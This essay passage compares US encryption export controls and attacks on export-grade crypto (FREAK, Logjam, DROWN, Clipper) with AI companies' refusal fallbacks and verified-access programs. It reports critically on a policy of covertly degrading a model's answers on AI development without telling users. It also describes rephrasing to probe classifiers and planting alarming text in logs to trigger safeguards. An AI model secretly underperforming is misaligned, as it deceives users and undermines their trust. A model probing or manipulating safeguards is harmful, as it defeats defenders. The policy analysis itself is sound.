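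If the government required licenses for AI answers, litigants would raise the arguments from *Bernstein* and *Junger* again, and judges would have to decide whether a model's output is speech and, if so, whose. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a company's refusal policy protects teaching and research only if the company writes that protection into it.

Fletcher's criticisms of the licensing system can still help whoever writes that policy. She argued that vague discretion makes people censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. A ban on anything that "could assist an attacker" is as vague as the standard she rejected, and may lead a cautious student to stop asking questions. A promise to answer whatever appears in standard undergraduate textbooks is much clearer. A reviewer can test it by giving the assistant exercises from those books and counting how many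 it refuses.

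## Giving the public a weaker version

A company that hesitates to answer a request can give a weaker answer instead of refusing, as Anthropic does when its system passes a blocked request to a less capable model. American officials made a similar compromise over encryption in the 1990s. They left Americans free to use encryption of any strength and let software firms sell a deliberately weakened version abroad.

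### Two strengths in one protocol

The weakened version, called export-grade encryption, typically had 40-bit keys, the longest that got quick export approval under the 1992 agreement. Netscape had to allow for it when designing SSL, the protocol that protected early web traffic and preceded today's TLS, because an American server would receive some visitors with strong browsers and others with export browsers. The solution, as the cryptographer Matthew Green describes it in *Attack of the week* (2015), is that the browser and the server begin each connection by comparing the encryption methods they support, and then use the best one they share.

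The weak mode used an existing cipher. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) explains that the browser kept only 40 bits of the key secret and sent the rest unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could read 88 bits of a 128-bit key.

Many Americans ended up with weak encryption too. A browser and a website had to use the same encryption method, so an American with a strong browser still got only 40-bit encryption on a foreign site that ran export software. Others had only the export edition, which many firms also sold in the United States. Meanwhile, Green writes that foreigners could easily get around the address checks on downloads of Netscape's strong edition.

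### What 40 bits were worth

A machine that tests a million keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 13 days, and on average finds the right one in half that time. The same machine would need nearly 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

Those times are a poor measure of safety, because a key search is easy to divide. A thousand machines can finish in a thousandth of the time, so the attacker's budget matters more than the speed of any one machine. Better hardware also makes a fixed key length weaker over time, since each doubling of speed offsets one bit. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a key loses the equivalent of 13 bits in 20 years.

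In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, published a recording of a Netscape session with 40-bit encryption and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, succeeded in August. He used a network of 120 computers, including two supercomputers, according to Garfinkel's *Netscape security encryption is cracked*. The search took eight days and covered slightly more than half the keys, which works out at roughly 800,000 keys a second. Three volunteers in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found the same key two hours earlier. Netscape said breaking a session took at least $10,000 worth of computing, but a student, Andrew Twyman, later reduced the cost to $584.

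Doligez wrote that exportable SSL was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to keep out amateurs, and that it had not kept them out. He advised people not to trust it with a credit card number. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken!* (1995), objected that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal a card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get one. That was a fair point about card numbers in 1995, but a session could also carry a bank password or a company's plans, which might well be worth more than $584. The price of breaking a session also kept falling. By 2016, Aviram and colleagues could test 515 million keys a second on a $400 graphics card, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes.

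American officials argued that even the government could not break longer keys in any useful time. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. Crowell answered that a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. In March 1998 a Justice Department official told the Senate that breaking one message encrypted with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers four months, and that the FBI did not have those resources.

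*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes a machine the foundation built to test such claims. An ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips that did nothing but try DES keys. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time, with a budget of about $210,000. In July 1998 the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the possibilities. That was lucky, but the full search would have taken less than ten days. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

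At that speed, the machine would have needed at most about six and a half years to find a 64-bit key. Twelve of these machines, for the same $3 million, would have needed less than seven months. Crowell may have been right about a Cray, but breaking DES did not require one.

| Date | Public key-breaking | Export rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | | Quick approval for keys of up to 40 bits |
| August 1995 | 40-bit Netscape session: 8 days | |
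| 1997 | 56-bit DES: about five months, using volunteers' computers | |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES: 39 days, using tens of thousands of computers | |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES: 56 hours, on one machine that cost under $250,000 | |
| September 1998 | | Most 56-bit exports freed from individual licensing |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES: nearly 23 hours | |
| January 2000 | | Key length no longer the main test |

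The January 1999 search combined EFF's machine with a worldwide team and tested over 240 billion keys a second, according to EFF (1999). Whitfield Diffie thought the 1998 machine mattered more than the earlier internet searches. In a statement that EFF published, he pointed out that nobody could use a vast public collaboration against real secret messages, because it couldn't be concealed. Someone could run a machine secretly in a private room.

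The government allowed exports of 56-bit encryption two months after a small nonprofit publicly broke a 56-bit key. Officials may have considered this a good length if they wanted foreign messages to stay readable, but they could not set a length that the NSA could break and others with a few hundred thousand dollars could not. In 1996, cryptographers had recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that needed protection for 20 years.

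### Weak modes that outlived the rules

The rules of January 2000 removed most of the reason for export-grade encryption, but programmers left it in their software. The 1999 TLS standard included it. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), the conventional advice to people running servers was to support every encryption method so that no visitor would fail to connect. Three attacks that researchers published in 2015 and 2016 showed that leaving the weak modes on was harmful, even though modern browsers had stopped asking for them.

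**FREAK** attacked RSA encryption, in which the public key is the product of two secret prime numbers. Export-grade RSA limited that product to 512 bits, small enough for an outsider to factor. Suppose an attacker controls a café's wireless router. A customer's browser requests ordinary RSA from a website, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key. The browser should reject a key it did not request, but a bug in several widely used programs made them accept it. The attacker can then factor the key and read or change everything sent over the connection.

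Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored such keys in about 7.5 hours each, for $104 of rented computing. That was too long to do while a page loaded. But generating new keys was slow, so a common type of server made one export key at startup and reused it until someone restarted the server. An attacker could factor that key once and attack every vulnerable browser that connected afterward. The researchers demonstrated this on the NSA's public website, which an outside company hosted.

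**Logjam** attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which a browser and server agree on a secret by exchanging numbers based on a large prime. Export mode limited the prime to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw in the protocol itself. The server signed the prime but not the mode it had chosen, so an attacker could request export mode and pass the signed reply to a browser that had asked for the strong mode.

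Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime it uses. The team spent a week of computing on each of two primes and could then break an individual connection that used either one in about 70 seconds. About 45,000 of the 539,000 popular sites that offered encrypted connections were vulnerable, and 92% of those used one of the two primes. Two weeks of computing was therefore enough to attack nearly 42,000 sites.

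**DROWN** could decrypt connections that did not use export-grade encryption. Suppose a company's website uses modern TLS, but its mail server still accepts SSL version 2, from 1995, and both have the same RSA key. The attacker records about 1,000 connections to the website, each of which begins with a secret that the browser has encrypted with that key. The attacker then alters these encrypted secrets and sends about 40,000 probes to the mail server. The server replies using 40-bit encryption, and the attacker can search through the 40-bit keys to learn whether an altered secret decrypted to a valid message. Each valid one narrows the possible values of the original secret, until the attacker can read one of the recorded connections.

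| Attack | What the export rules had weakened | Attacker's work | Vulnerable servers when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | RSA keys | 7.5 hours and $104 per key | 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates; 26.3% of all HTTPS servers |
| Logjam, May 2015 | Diffie-Hellman primes | One week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection | 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the top million domains; 3.4% of servers with browser-trusted certificates |
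| DROWN, March 2016 | Secret keys of ordinary ciphers | Under 8 hours and $440 | 33% of all HTTPS servers; 22% of those with browser-trusted certificates |

HTTPS is web traffic protected by SSL or TLS. The FREAK figures come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). All these percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not actual victims. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. In the days after the announcement, Adrian's team tested visitors to a website about the attack and found that 18% of 1.2 million page loads were vulnerable, though people who visit such a site are not a typical sample.

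Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. That is probably right, since there would have been no weak keys to fall back to. But programmers also contributed by introducing the browser bug, and server operators could have switched off the weak export modes at any time in fifteen years. Some tried and failed, because a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let outsiders select those modes even after an administrator had disabled them.

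How quickly the weakness disappeared depended on who controlled the servers. Censys found that the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within about a week of the FREAK announcement. Most of the vulnerable servers had belonged to a few content distribution companies, such as Akamai, which run websites for many customers and could change thousands of servers at once. Among the top million domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. DROWN, which often involved forgotten mail servers, was slower to fix. After 25 days, 28% of all HTTPS servers were still vulnerable, down from 33%.

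### Falling back to a less capable model

Like export-grade encryption, an AI fallback is meant to give ordinary users something useful while withholding the ability its developer considers dangerous. By August 2026, Anthropic was redirecting blocked biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 and notifying the user. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design triggered the switch.

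How much quality a user loses depends on the question. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic executive, said at launch that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, the original fallback model. An average over many tests is a poor guide to how much users lose on the requests that classifiers block. A student who asks how vaccines work probably gets as good an answer from the older model. A security engineer who needs help finding a subtle flaw may lose most of the benefit, because the company chose the fallback model for its weakness at that kind of work.

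A company can measure the loss by sampling blocked requests that reviewers consider legitimate, running them through both models, and asking specialists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should report the results by subject, because a small average loss could hide a large one among the professionals who most needed the stronger model.

The fallback also needs regular review, for the same reason a fixed key length did. A model that was safely behind the frontier in June may be no better than a free open-weight model by December, and restricting users to it would then protect nobody. Anthropic has moved faster than the export officials did. It sent biology requests to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and to Opus 5 by August, while the limit for easy export stayed at 40 bits for about six years.

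### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users could not see. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the system would detect requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and make its answers less effective without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the card, Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

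AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Others pointed out that Anthropic would keep using the full model for its own research.

Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once and apologized. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that building one takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which had let it launch quickly with very few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model's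 API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should drop this category of restriction entirely.

Anthropic is right that visible blocks make probing easier. If one rephrasing in fifty gets past a classifier, an attacker who sees every block needs about fifty attempts on average and knows when one has worked. If the limit is hidden, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and requires expertise.

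Despite that advantage, a hidden safeguard seriously harms honest users. A researcher who asks for help with a new training method and gets deliberately poor code may conclude that the method doesn't work. She has no reason to try another model or complain. The company also loses the reports that would reveal its mistakes, so it has little basis for saying that the safeguard has few false positives. The 0.03% figure measures how many requests the restriction affects, not how many it affects wrongly. A sentence in a long safety report discloses the policy, but users still can't tell which answers to distrust.

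Weak encryption did the most harm when users didn't know it was weak. A buyer who knew that a product used 40-bit keys could avoid using it for secrets or add a second layer of protection. Victims of the FREAK attack didn't know to take either precaution, because their browsers had requested strong encryption and didn't show that they had received a weaker kind.

Anyone writing such a policy should therefore require a notice every time the system substitutes a weaker model, and should check that the notice reaches the person who needs it. Suppose a hospital uses another company's security product built on Claude. When Claude refuses a request, the API sends the reason to that company's software, and the hospital's analyst sees it only if the software passes it on.

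### Who is left with the weakness

Export-grade encryption weakened the protection itself, so anyone who could break a 40-bit key could read the messages, including criminals. A weaker fallback model gives its user less help but doesn't expose her conversations to outsiders, so the damage is usually smaller.

Limits on a hosted model are also much easier to undo than the export modes, which sat on millions of servers that belonged to other people, many of whom did not know the modes were there. Anthropic changed the hidden limits within days. The content distribution companies similarly removed most of their weak keys within about a week.

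Still, work done with a weaker model can persist in other people's systems. Suppose an engineer asks Fable to review her login software, a classifier blocks the request, and the fallback model finds three of the software's four serious flaws. She fixes the three and ships the product. Even if Anthropic relaxes the classifier the next month, the fourth flaw stays in her customers' systems until someone finds it. A notice that the fallback model had done the review would give her the chance to arrange a second one before shipping.

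Attackers might also learn to trigger the fallback deliberately, much as they could force a browser into export mode. As Hugging Face found after its break-in, attack commands in a log can set off a commercial model's safeguards. An intruder who knew this could scatter alarming but useless text through malware or server logs, so that the defender's assistant refused to read them or switched to a weaker model. An AI company can test for this by adding such text to harmless files and checking whether it triggers the company's classifiers. Until the company fixes the problem, defenders need a second tool for the material their usual assistant will not analyze.

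## Giving verified professionals wider access

Blocks and weaker answers affect professionals most, because their daily work often involves requests that set off a security classifier. Telling the assistant that the work is legitimate does not help much. In the tests by Campbell and colleagues, students who wrote that they had permission were refused more often. A company can help more by verifying who these users are and relaxing the safeguards for them. Export officials similarly relaxed controls for buyers with a recognized need for strong encryption, and how well this worked depended largely on what buyers had to prove and how often.

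### Licenses, banks and foreign subsidiaries

Under the arms rules' case-by-case licensing, the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a license and on what terms, as the export lawyers Altman and McGlone explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996). The department sometimes refused an export that the NSA would have approved, mainly because of the buyer or the country, often China.

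Banks had an easier time because products designed for banking and restricted to money transactions came under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, whatever cipher they used. In practice, the NSA and the Commerce Department still tended to ask how strong the encryption was. An unusually strong cipher in a product with a simple purpose suggested that someone meant to use the product for something else.

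Officials could grant this exception without investigating each bank, because the product itself limited how banks could use it. A cash machine that encrypts only withdrawals is of little use to a spy who wants to encrypt messages. A general-purpose AI model has no such limit, so most of the checks have to be on the user.

The rules of January 2000 made License Exception ENC the main route for exporting strong encryption, and it still is. The Commerce Department's regulations sort exports under it roughly by sensitivity:

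- Foreign subsidiaries of American companies can receive encryption without any prior review, except in embargoed countries.
- For most ordinary products, the exporter decides which category fits and ships at once. This is called self-classification, and in many cases the exporter must also send the government a yearly report.
- For more sensitive products, such as certain encryption chips and source code that is not public, the exporter files a classification request with technical details and can usually ship 30 days later. Some sales to foreign governments still need a license.

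ENC is much faster than the old licensing because the government reviews each product at most once instead of reviewing every sale. Self-classification depends on the threat of prosecution for a false filing. AI companies have borrowed the method by letting applicants attest to their own security controls, but the main penalty for a false statement is losing access rather than prosecution.

### Taking a telephone to Belgium

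Matt Blaze, a cryptography researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tried to obey the arms export rules partly to find out what would happen. He was going to England and Belgium on business and wanted to take a secure telephone, a small box that scrambles calls. The government had already approved the model for sale abroad, but a traveler carrying one still needed a temporary export license. Blaze (1995) tells the story in *My life as an international arms courier*.

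The license arrived about two weeks before he left. It required him to complete a shipper's export declaration and show it to a Customs officer at the airport, who would endorse the license. Nobody in the government could tell him where to get the form, but Customs assured him by telephone that he could fill it out at the airport. When he reached JFK, two and a half hours before his flight, he learned that he should have already filled it out in duplicate and that the office had no blank copies. He was also in the wrong building, and the cargo building, where he needed to go, was probably closed. With less than an hour left, two officers decided it would do no harm to sign the license if he promised to have his lawyer sort out the declaration.

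Coming home took an extra hour. The officer who dealt with him had evidently never seen such a license and didn't know where to record that the telephone had returned. They settled on a photocopy, and she stamped the back of the original.

Blaze concluded that an individual traveler could not follow all the rules, and that probably nobody would have noticed if he had packed the telephone without telling anyone. His trouble came after he got the license, because the government had designed the procedure for cargo, and the officers at the passenger terminal had neither the forms nor the computer for it.

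Officials had already discussed exempting travelers like him, but the exemption had not taken effect. In 1996 the State Department let American citizens take encryption hardware and software abroad temporarily without a license. Other countries had the same gap. When Peter Gutmann asked New Zealand's foreign ministry in 1998 about taking encryption on a trip, the ministry told him to apply for a standard export permit naming himself as both the source and the destination (*My life as a Kiwi arms courier*).

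Verified users of AI models can also be approved and still lack wider access. On most of Anthropic's products, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the new permissions to the right people. OpenAI leaves its wider permissions off by default, and a program that omits one setting from its request gets the standard safeguards. A company can find such problems by repeating Blaze's experiment. An employee applies as an outsider with an ordinary account, follows only the public instructions, and records the hours until the first useful answer.

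### Clipper and the 56-bit offer

The government also tried offering wider export permission in exchange for a way to read the traffic. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that used DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip, and that AT&T agreed to switch after the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The chip was announced in April 1993. It used a new NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key, and manufacturers would be able to export products containing the chip.

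Clipper used key escrow, a form of key recovery in which government agencies held the spare keys. It was meant to work like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a built-in key. Two agencies each held one share of a copy of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its built-in key.
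3. Agents with a wiretap recorded the block and the call. They decrypted the outer layer of the block with a key common to all the chips, and read the serial number.
4. They gave the serial number to the two agencies, combined the two shares, and used the result to recover the key for the call.

Critics asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. In 1994 Blaze found that a user could keep the strong cipher while blocking the government's access. AT&T was the only company that built a full product on the system.

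In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced a softer version. For two years from January 1, 1997, companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products with it. Companies could export products that met the key recovery criteria without a license, at any key length. IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and others formed a coalition to build such a system. Altman and McGlone thought it might appeal to companies that controlled their own software and wanted to be able to trace misconduct. Makers of voice products had no interest. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to refuse, since the U.S. government might obtain their keys. The two lawyers asked whether an American company would accept software whose keys the French government might obtain.

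In September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration freed most 56-bit exports from individual licensing, whether or not the company had promised key recovery. Companies that had made the promise gained only a few months' or years' head start. The permission to export 56-bit products was also losing its value, since a $250,000 machine had broken a 56-bit key that July.

### Data retention as the price of access

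AI companies make a similar trade. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program for security professionals as giving them models without the filters in exchange for closer monitoring. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data and, by default, to let its staff review sessions that its automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can take part without retention, but only for work on their own systems. OpenAI handles retention separately from access, so approved customers do not automatically get the right to have nothing stored. Customers that have that right must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using its most specialized security model.

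Data retention intrudes less than Clipper did in one respect. Clipper let the government listen to conversations between other people. An AI company is already a party to the conversation, since its machines must process a request to answer it, so retention only extends how long the company keeps the text.

Retention also has a better chance of working. A criminal lost nothing by avoiding Clipper, because strong ciphers were available for free. Someone who switches to an open-weight model to avoid a hosted model's monitoring gets weaker help, at least for the months it takes open models to catch up. Offering wider access in exchange for monitoring is therefore most useful while a model is new. Once a free model can do the same work, professionals have less reason to accept monitoring and impostors have none, so the company should expect both to leave.

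The old system was more careful in other ways. Under Clipper, agents needed the cooperation of two separate agencies to decrypt a call, while an AI company can decide by itself to look at a flagged session. Security work also produces unusually sensitive records. A tester's logs may describe an unrepaired flaw in a client's payment system, and the client, who did not join the program, has as much to lose from a leak as the tester. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organizations will keep this data in cloud storage they control. That would make Anthropic's own store a less valuable target, but it would not help with ineligible small firms and individuals.

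### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, only about 40 organizations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software (CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). A separate Cyber Verification Program offered other professionals one level of wider access to less powerful models. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels, all of which include Mythos. The table shows these levels as of the start of December, along with the two that OpenAI offers. Red teaming means imitating an attacker to test a defense.

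| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is for | Number of users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, offensive tools, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
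| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, sorting flaws, checking fixes | The organization assigns users | None; depends on the review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled research on flaws | The organization assigns users | None; depends on the review |

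Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, describes the company's tiers. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose. The company also warns that it will still block some approved users' requests by mistake.

A hospital or water company usually belongs in Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, the top tier. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test critical infrastructure systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

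Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organization attests that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (long passwords that programs use to reach the model) every seven days. From December 15, 2026, users must use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, meaning one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys will stop working. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant sign-in, along with company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

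An in-house red team must also prove that it belongs to a serious security program. It can point to a current ISO 27001 security certificate, the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. The team names its leader, gives its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also provides staff certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

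Under the seat limits, a large company could inadvertently cut off its own testers by appointing a few more administrators. In Claude Console, the product for developers, every administrator of the organization counts as a user, and if the total exceeds the limit, every team loses access until the total is back within it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started its program as a pilot on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing software or someone preparing to attack it. When the wording doesn't show which, the user's identity may help. By April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*), while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos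 Preview to a few dozen organizations.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers on August 10. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who defend essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Even organizations with Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the model.

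Individuals prove their identity with a government ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process is run by Persona, an identity-checking company that Anthropic also uses. The process also includes other identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI makes its own decision afterward, so passing does not guarantee approval.

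Individual members must also sign in with a hardware passkey. A passkey replaces a password with a stored secret that the user never types and the device never sends to a website, so a fake login page cannot capture it. OpenAI requires a separate physical key because someone could sync a passkey on a phone or in a password manager to another machine. It first announced that the rule would take effect on June 1 and apply only to users of its most permissive models (OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*). It later extended the rule to all individual members from September 1, and existing members had until October 1 under its current instructions. Organizations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

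Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. An independent researcher can therefore get Anthropic's strongest public model with some hacking safeguards relaxed, but not OpenAI's.

### Programs for biologists

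Approval for security work does not relax any other safeguard. A toxicologist on a hospital's security team would need a second approval for her laboratory questions, through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. That program reportedly grants access for a year as standard, or for six months for a single project. Expiry dates make sense for laboratories, where staff and projects change often, because someone has to check again. OpenAI has a counterpart called Trusted Access for Biology Research, and a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind.

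Anthropic also uses a simpler check for its discounted team plan for scientists. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register, and they then add the other lab members. This method would also suit safety programs, because a doctoral student has few credentials of her own, but her supervisor knows what she is working on.

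### A bug hunter and a small testing firm

Suppose an independent bug hunter earns her living from bounty programs, and Claude keeps blocking her when she tries to confirm a flaw. She can apply for wider access as an individual if she has a paid plan. She photographs her passport, describes her work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, was working in Claude Code when Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped an answer and passed the session to Opus 4.8. Van de Meer (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that he applied and got access the same day, under the earlier single-level program.

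Defense Access covers most of what the bug hunter does. Anthropic counts bounty research as internal use, so she needs no further permission as long as she follows each bounty program's rules. She runs into difficulty when a software maker doubts that a flaw is serious and wants a full working exploit. Defense Access covers confirming a flaw, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Reasonable people will disagree about where confirming a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, as with the proofs of concept that experts scored for Saebo and colleagues.

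She could set up a company. A testing firm can support a Red Team application with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. If her next discovery were credited to the company, she would have that evidence. She would still need a suitable business account and all the security controls, including background checks, even if she were the only employee. Anthropic also says that matching the evidence list does not guarantee approval.

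Now take a firm with five penetration testers and no CVE credit, accreditation or membership in the main industry body. Anthropic asks such a firm for all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognized offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

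An established firm could collect these in an afternoon. The security controls may take longer, since a firm whose testers use their own laptops has to buy and set up new ones. The instructions for API keys are also inconsistent. The application calls for keys that change weekly, but the setup steps for Claude Console require Red Team users to turn them off.

The firm applies for Red Team Access and, if it qualifies, gets Defense Access while it waits. Before it can test a customer's systems, which counts as external use, it needs a separate approval, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm's own staff must run the model, and customers may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A company officer must sign off. The firm can file this second application as soon as it has any tier, so it could be ready in a little over two weeks if Anthropic met its targets.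 Anthropic says it is not meeting its target for Red Team reviews.

A wait of two or three weeks compares well with the weeks or months that exporters waited under the arms rules. More importantly, Anthropic approves the service, not each client, so the firm doesn't have to reapply whenever it wins a contract. ENC treats products similarly. The firm has to make sure that every client has authorized the test, because Anthropic cannot check each one.

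### Who is left out

The evidence lists favor people who already have a career. A student can describe her coursework and apply for Defense Access, and a university can apply on behalf of its staff and students. Someone teaching herself at home has less evidence to submit, and she cannot qualify for Red Team Access however skilled she is. Cryptography gained a great deal from people who would have failed such a test. Zimmermann came from outside the field, and Bernstein was a doctoral student when he wrote Snuffle.

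The identity checks exclude anyone who works under a pseudonym. Many security researchers do, sometimes because companies have threatened to sue them over flaws they reported. One of the volunteers who scanned PGP's source code called himself Antonomasia, and neither company's check can recognize such a person's record without learning their real name.

Access also depends on nationality and location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's October version of *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organization, including the laws where it operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable and resemble the country and customer limits in License Exception ACE. But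 a defender in an excluded country faces the same attackers as everyone else, and those attackers can act without approval.

Some applicants fail for reasons unrelated to risk. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April explains that he could not use the new security settings with his work email. Support suggested a personal address, so he opened a new account, passed the identity check again, and was then told that he might be ineligible. His old account still had access, but he needed the new one approved before the deadline for the security settings. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another applicant says he passed the identity check but OpenAI refused him, although Anthropic had verified him instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi,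 a certified bug bounty hunter, reports that the check of his documents kept failing and restarting.

These complaints come from people who had a bad experience, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. But they show that applicants can do little about a mistake. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or reveal the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people apply again after seven days, which helps if they can guess what went wrong.

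### Stolen and lent credentials

An identity check links an account to a real person only on the day of the check. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Hardware keys protect well against remote theft. A criminal in another country who tricks a researcher into typing her password still cannot sign in without the key on her desk. Hardware keys do much less to prevent lending, since she can hand hers to a friend, and they do nothing to stop malicious software that waits until she has signed in and then uses her session. Replacing API keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. If thieves are equally likely to copy a key at any point in the week, it works for three and a half days on average after the theft. That is long enough to do serious harm, which is a good argument for ending long-lived keys,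 as Anthropic plans to do.

On Anthropic's Team plan, which is for smaller groups, approval applies to every user, and the administrator cannot limit it to some of them. If a 40-person company has two security engineers, the other 38 employees also get wider access without needing it, and a thief can target the account of the most careless of the 40. The company could avoid this by putting its security staff in a separate organization and applying from there. Anthropic ought to suggest that or let administrators choose which users get wider access.

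Because some impostors will get in, the company also has to detect them afterward. Suppose ten get in and each runs 20 harmful sessions a day. They complete 6,000 sessions if the company takes 30 days to close their accounts, but 600 if it takes three. Closing the accounts ten times as fast prevents as much harm as an entry check that stops nine of the ten, without turning away honest applicants. This applies only to harm that builds up over many sessions. An impostor who needs a single answer gets it before the company can react, so the company has to rely more on the entry check for the most dangerous requests.

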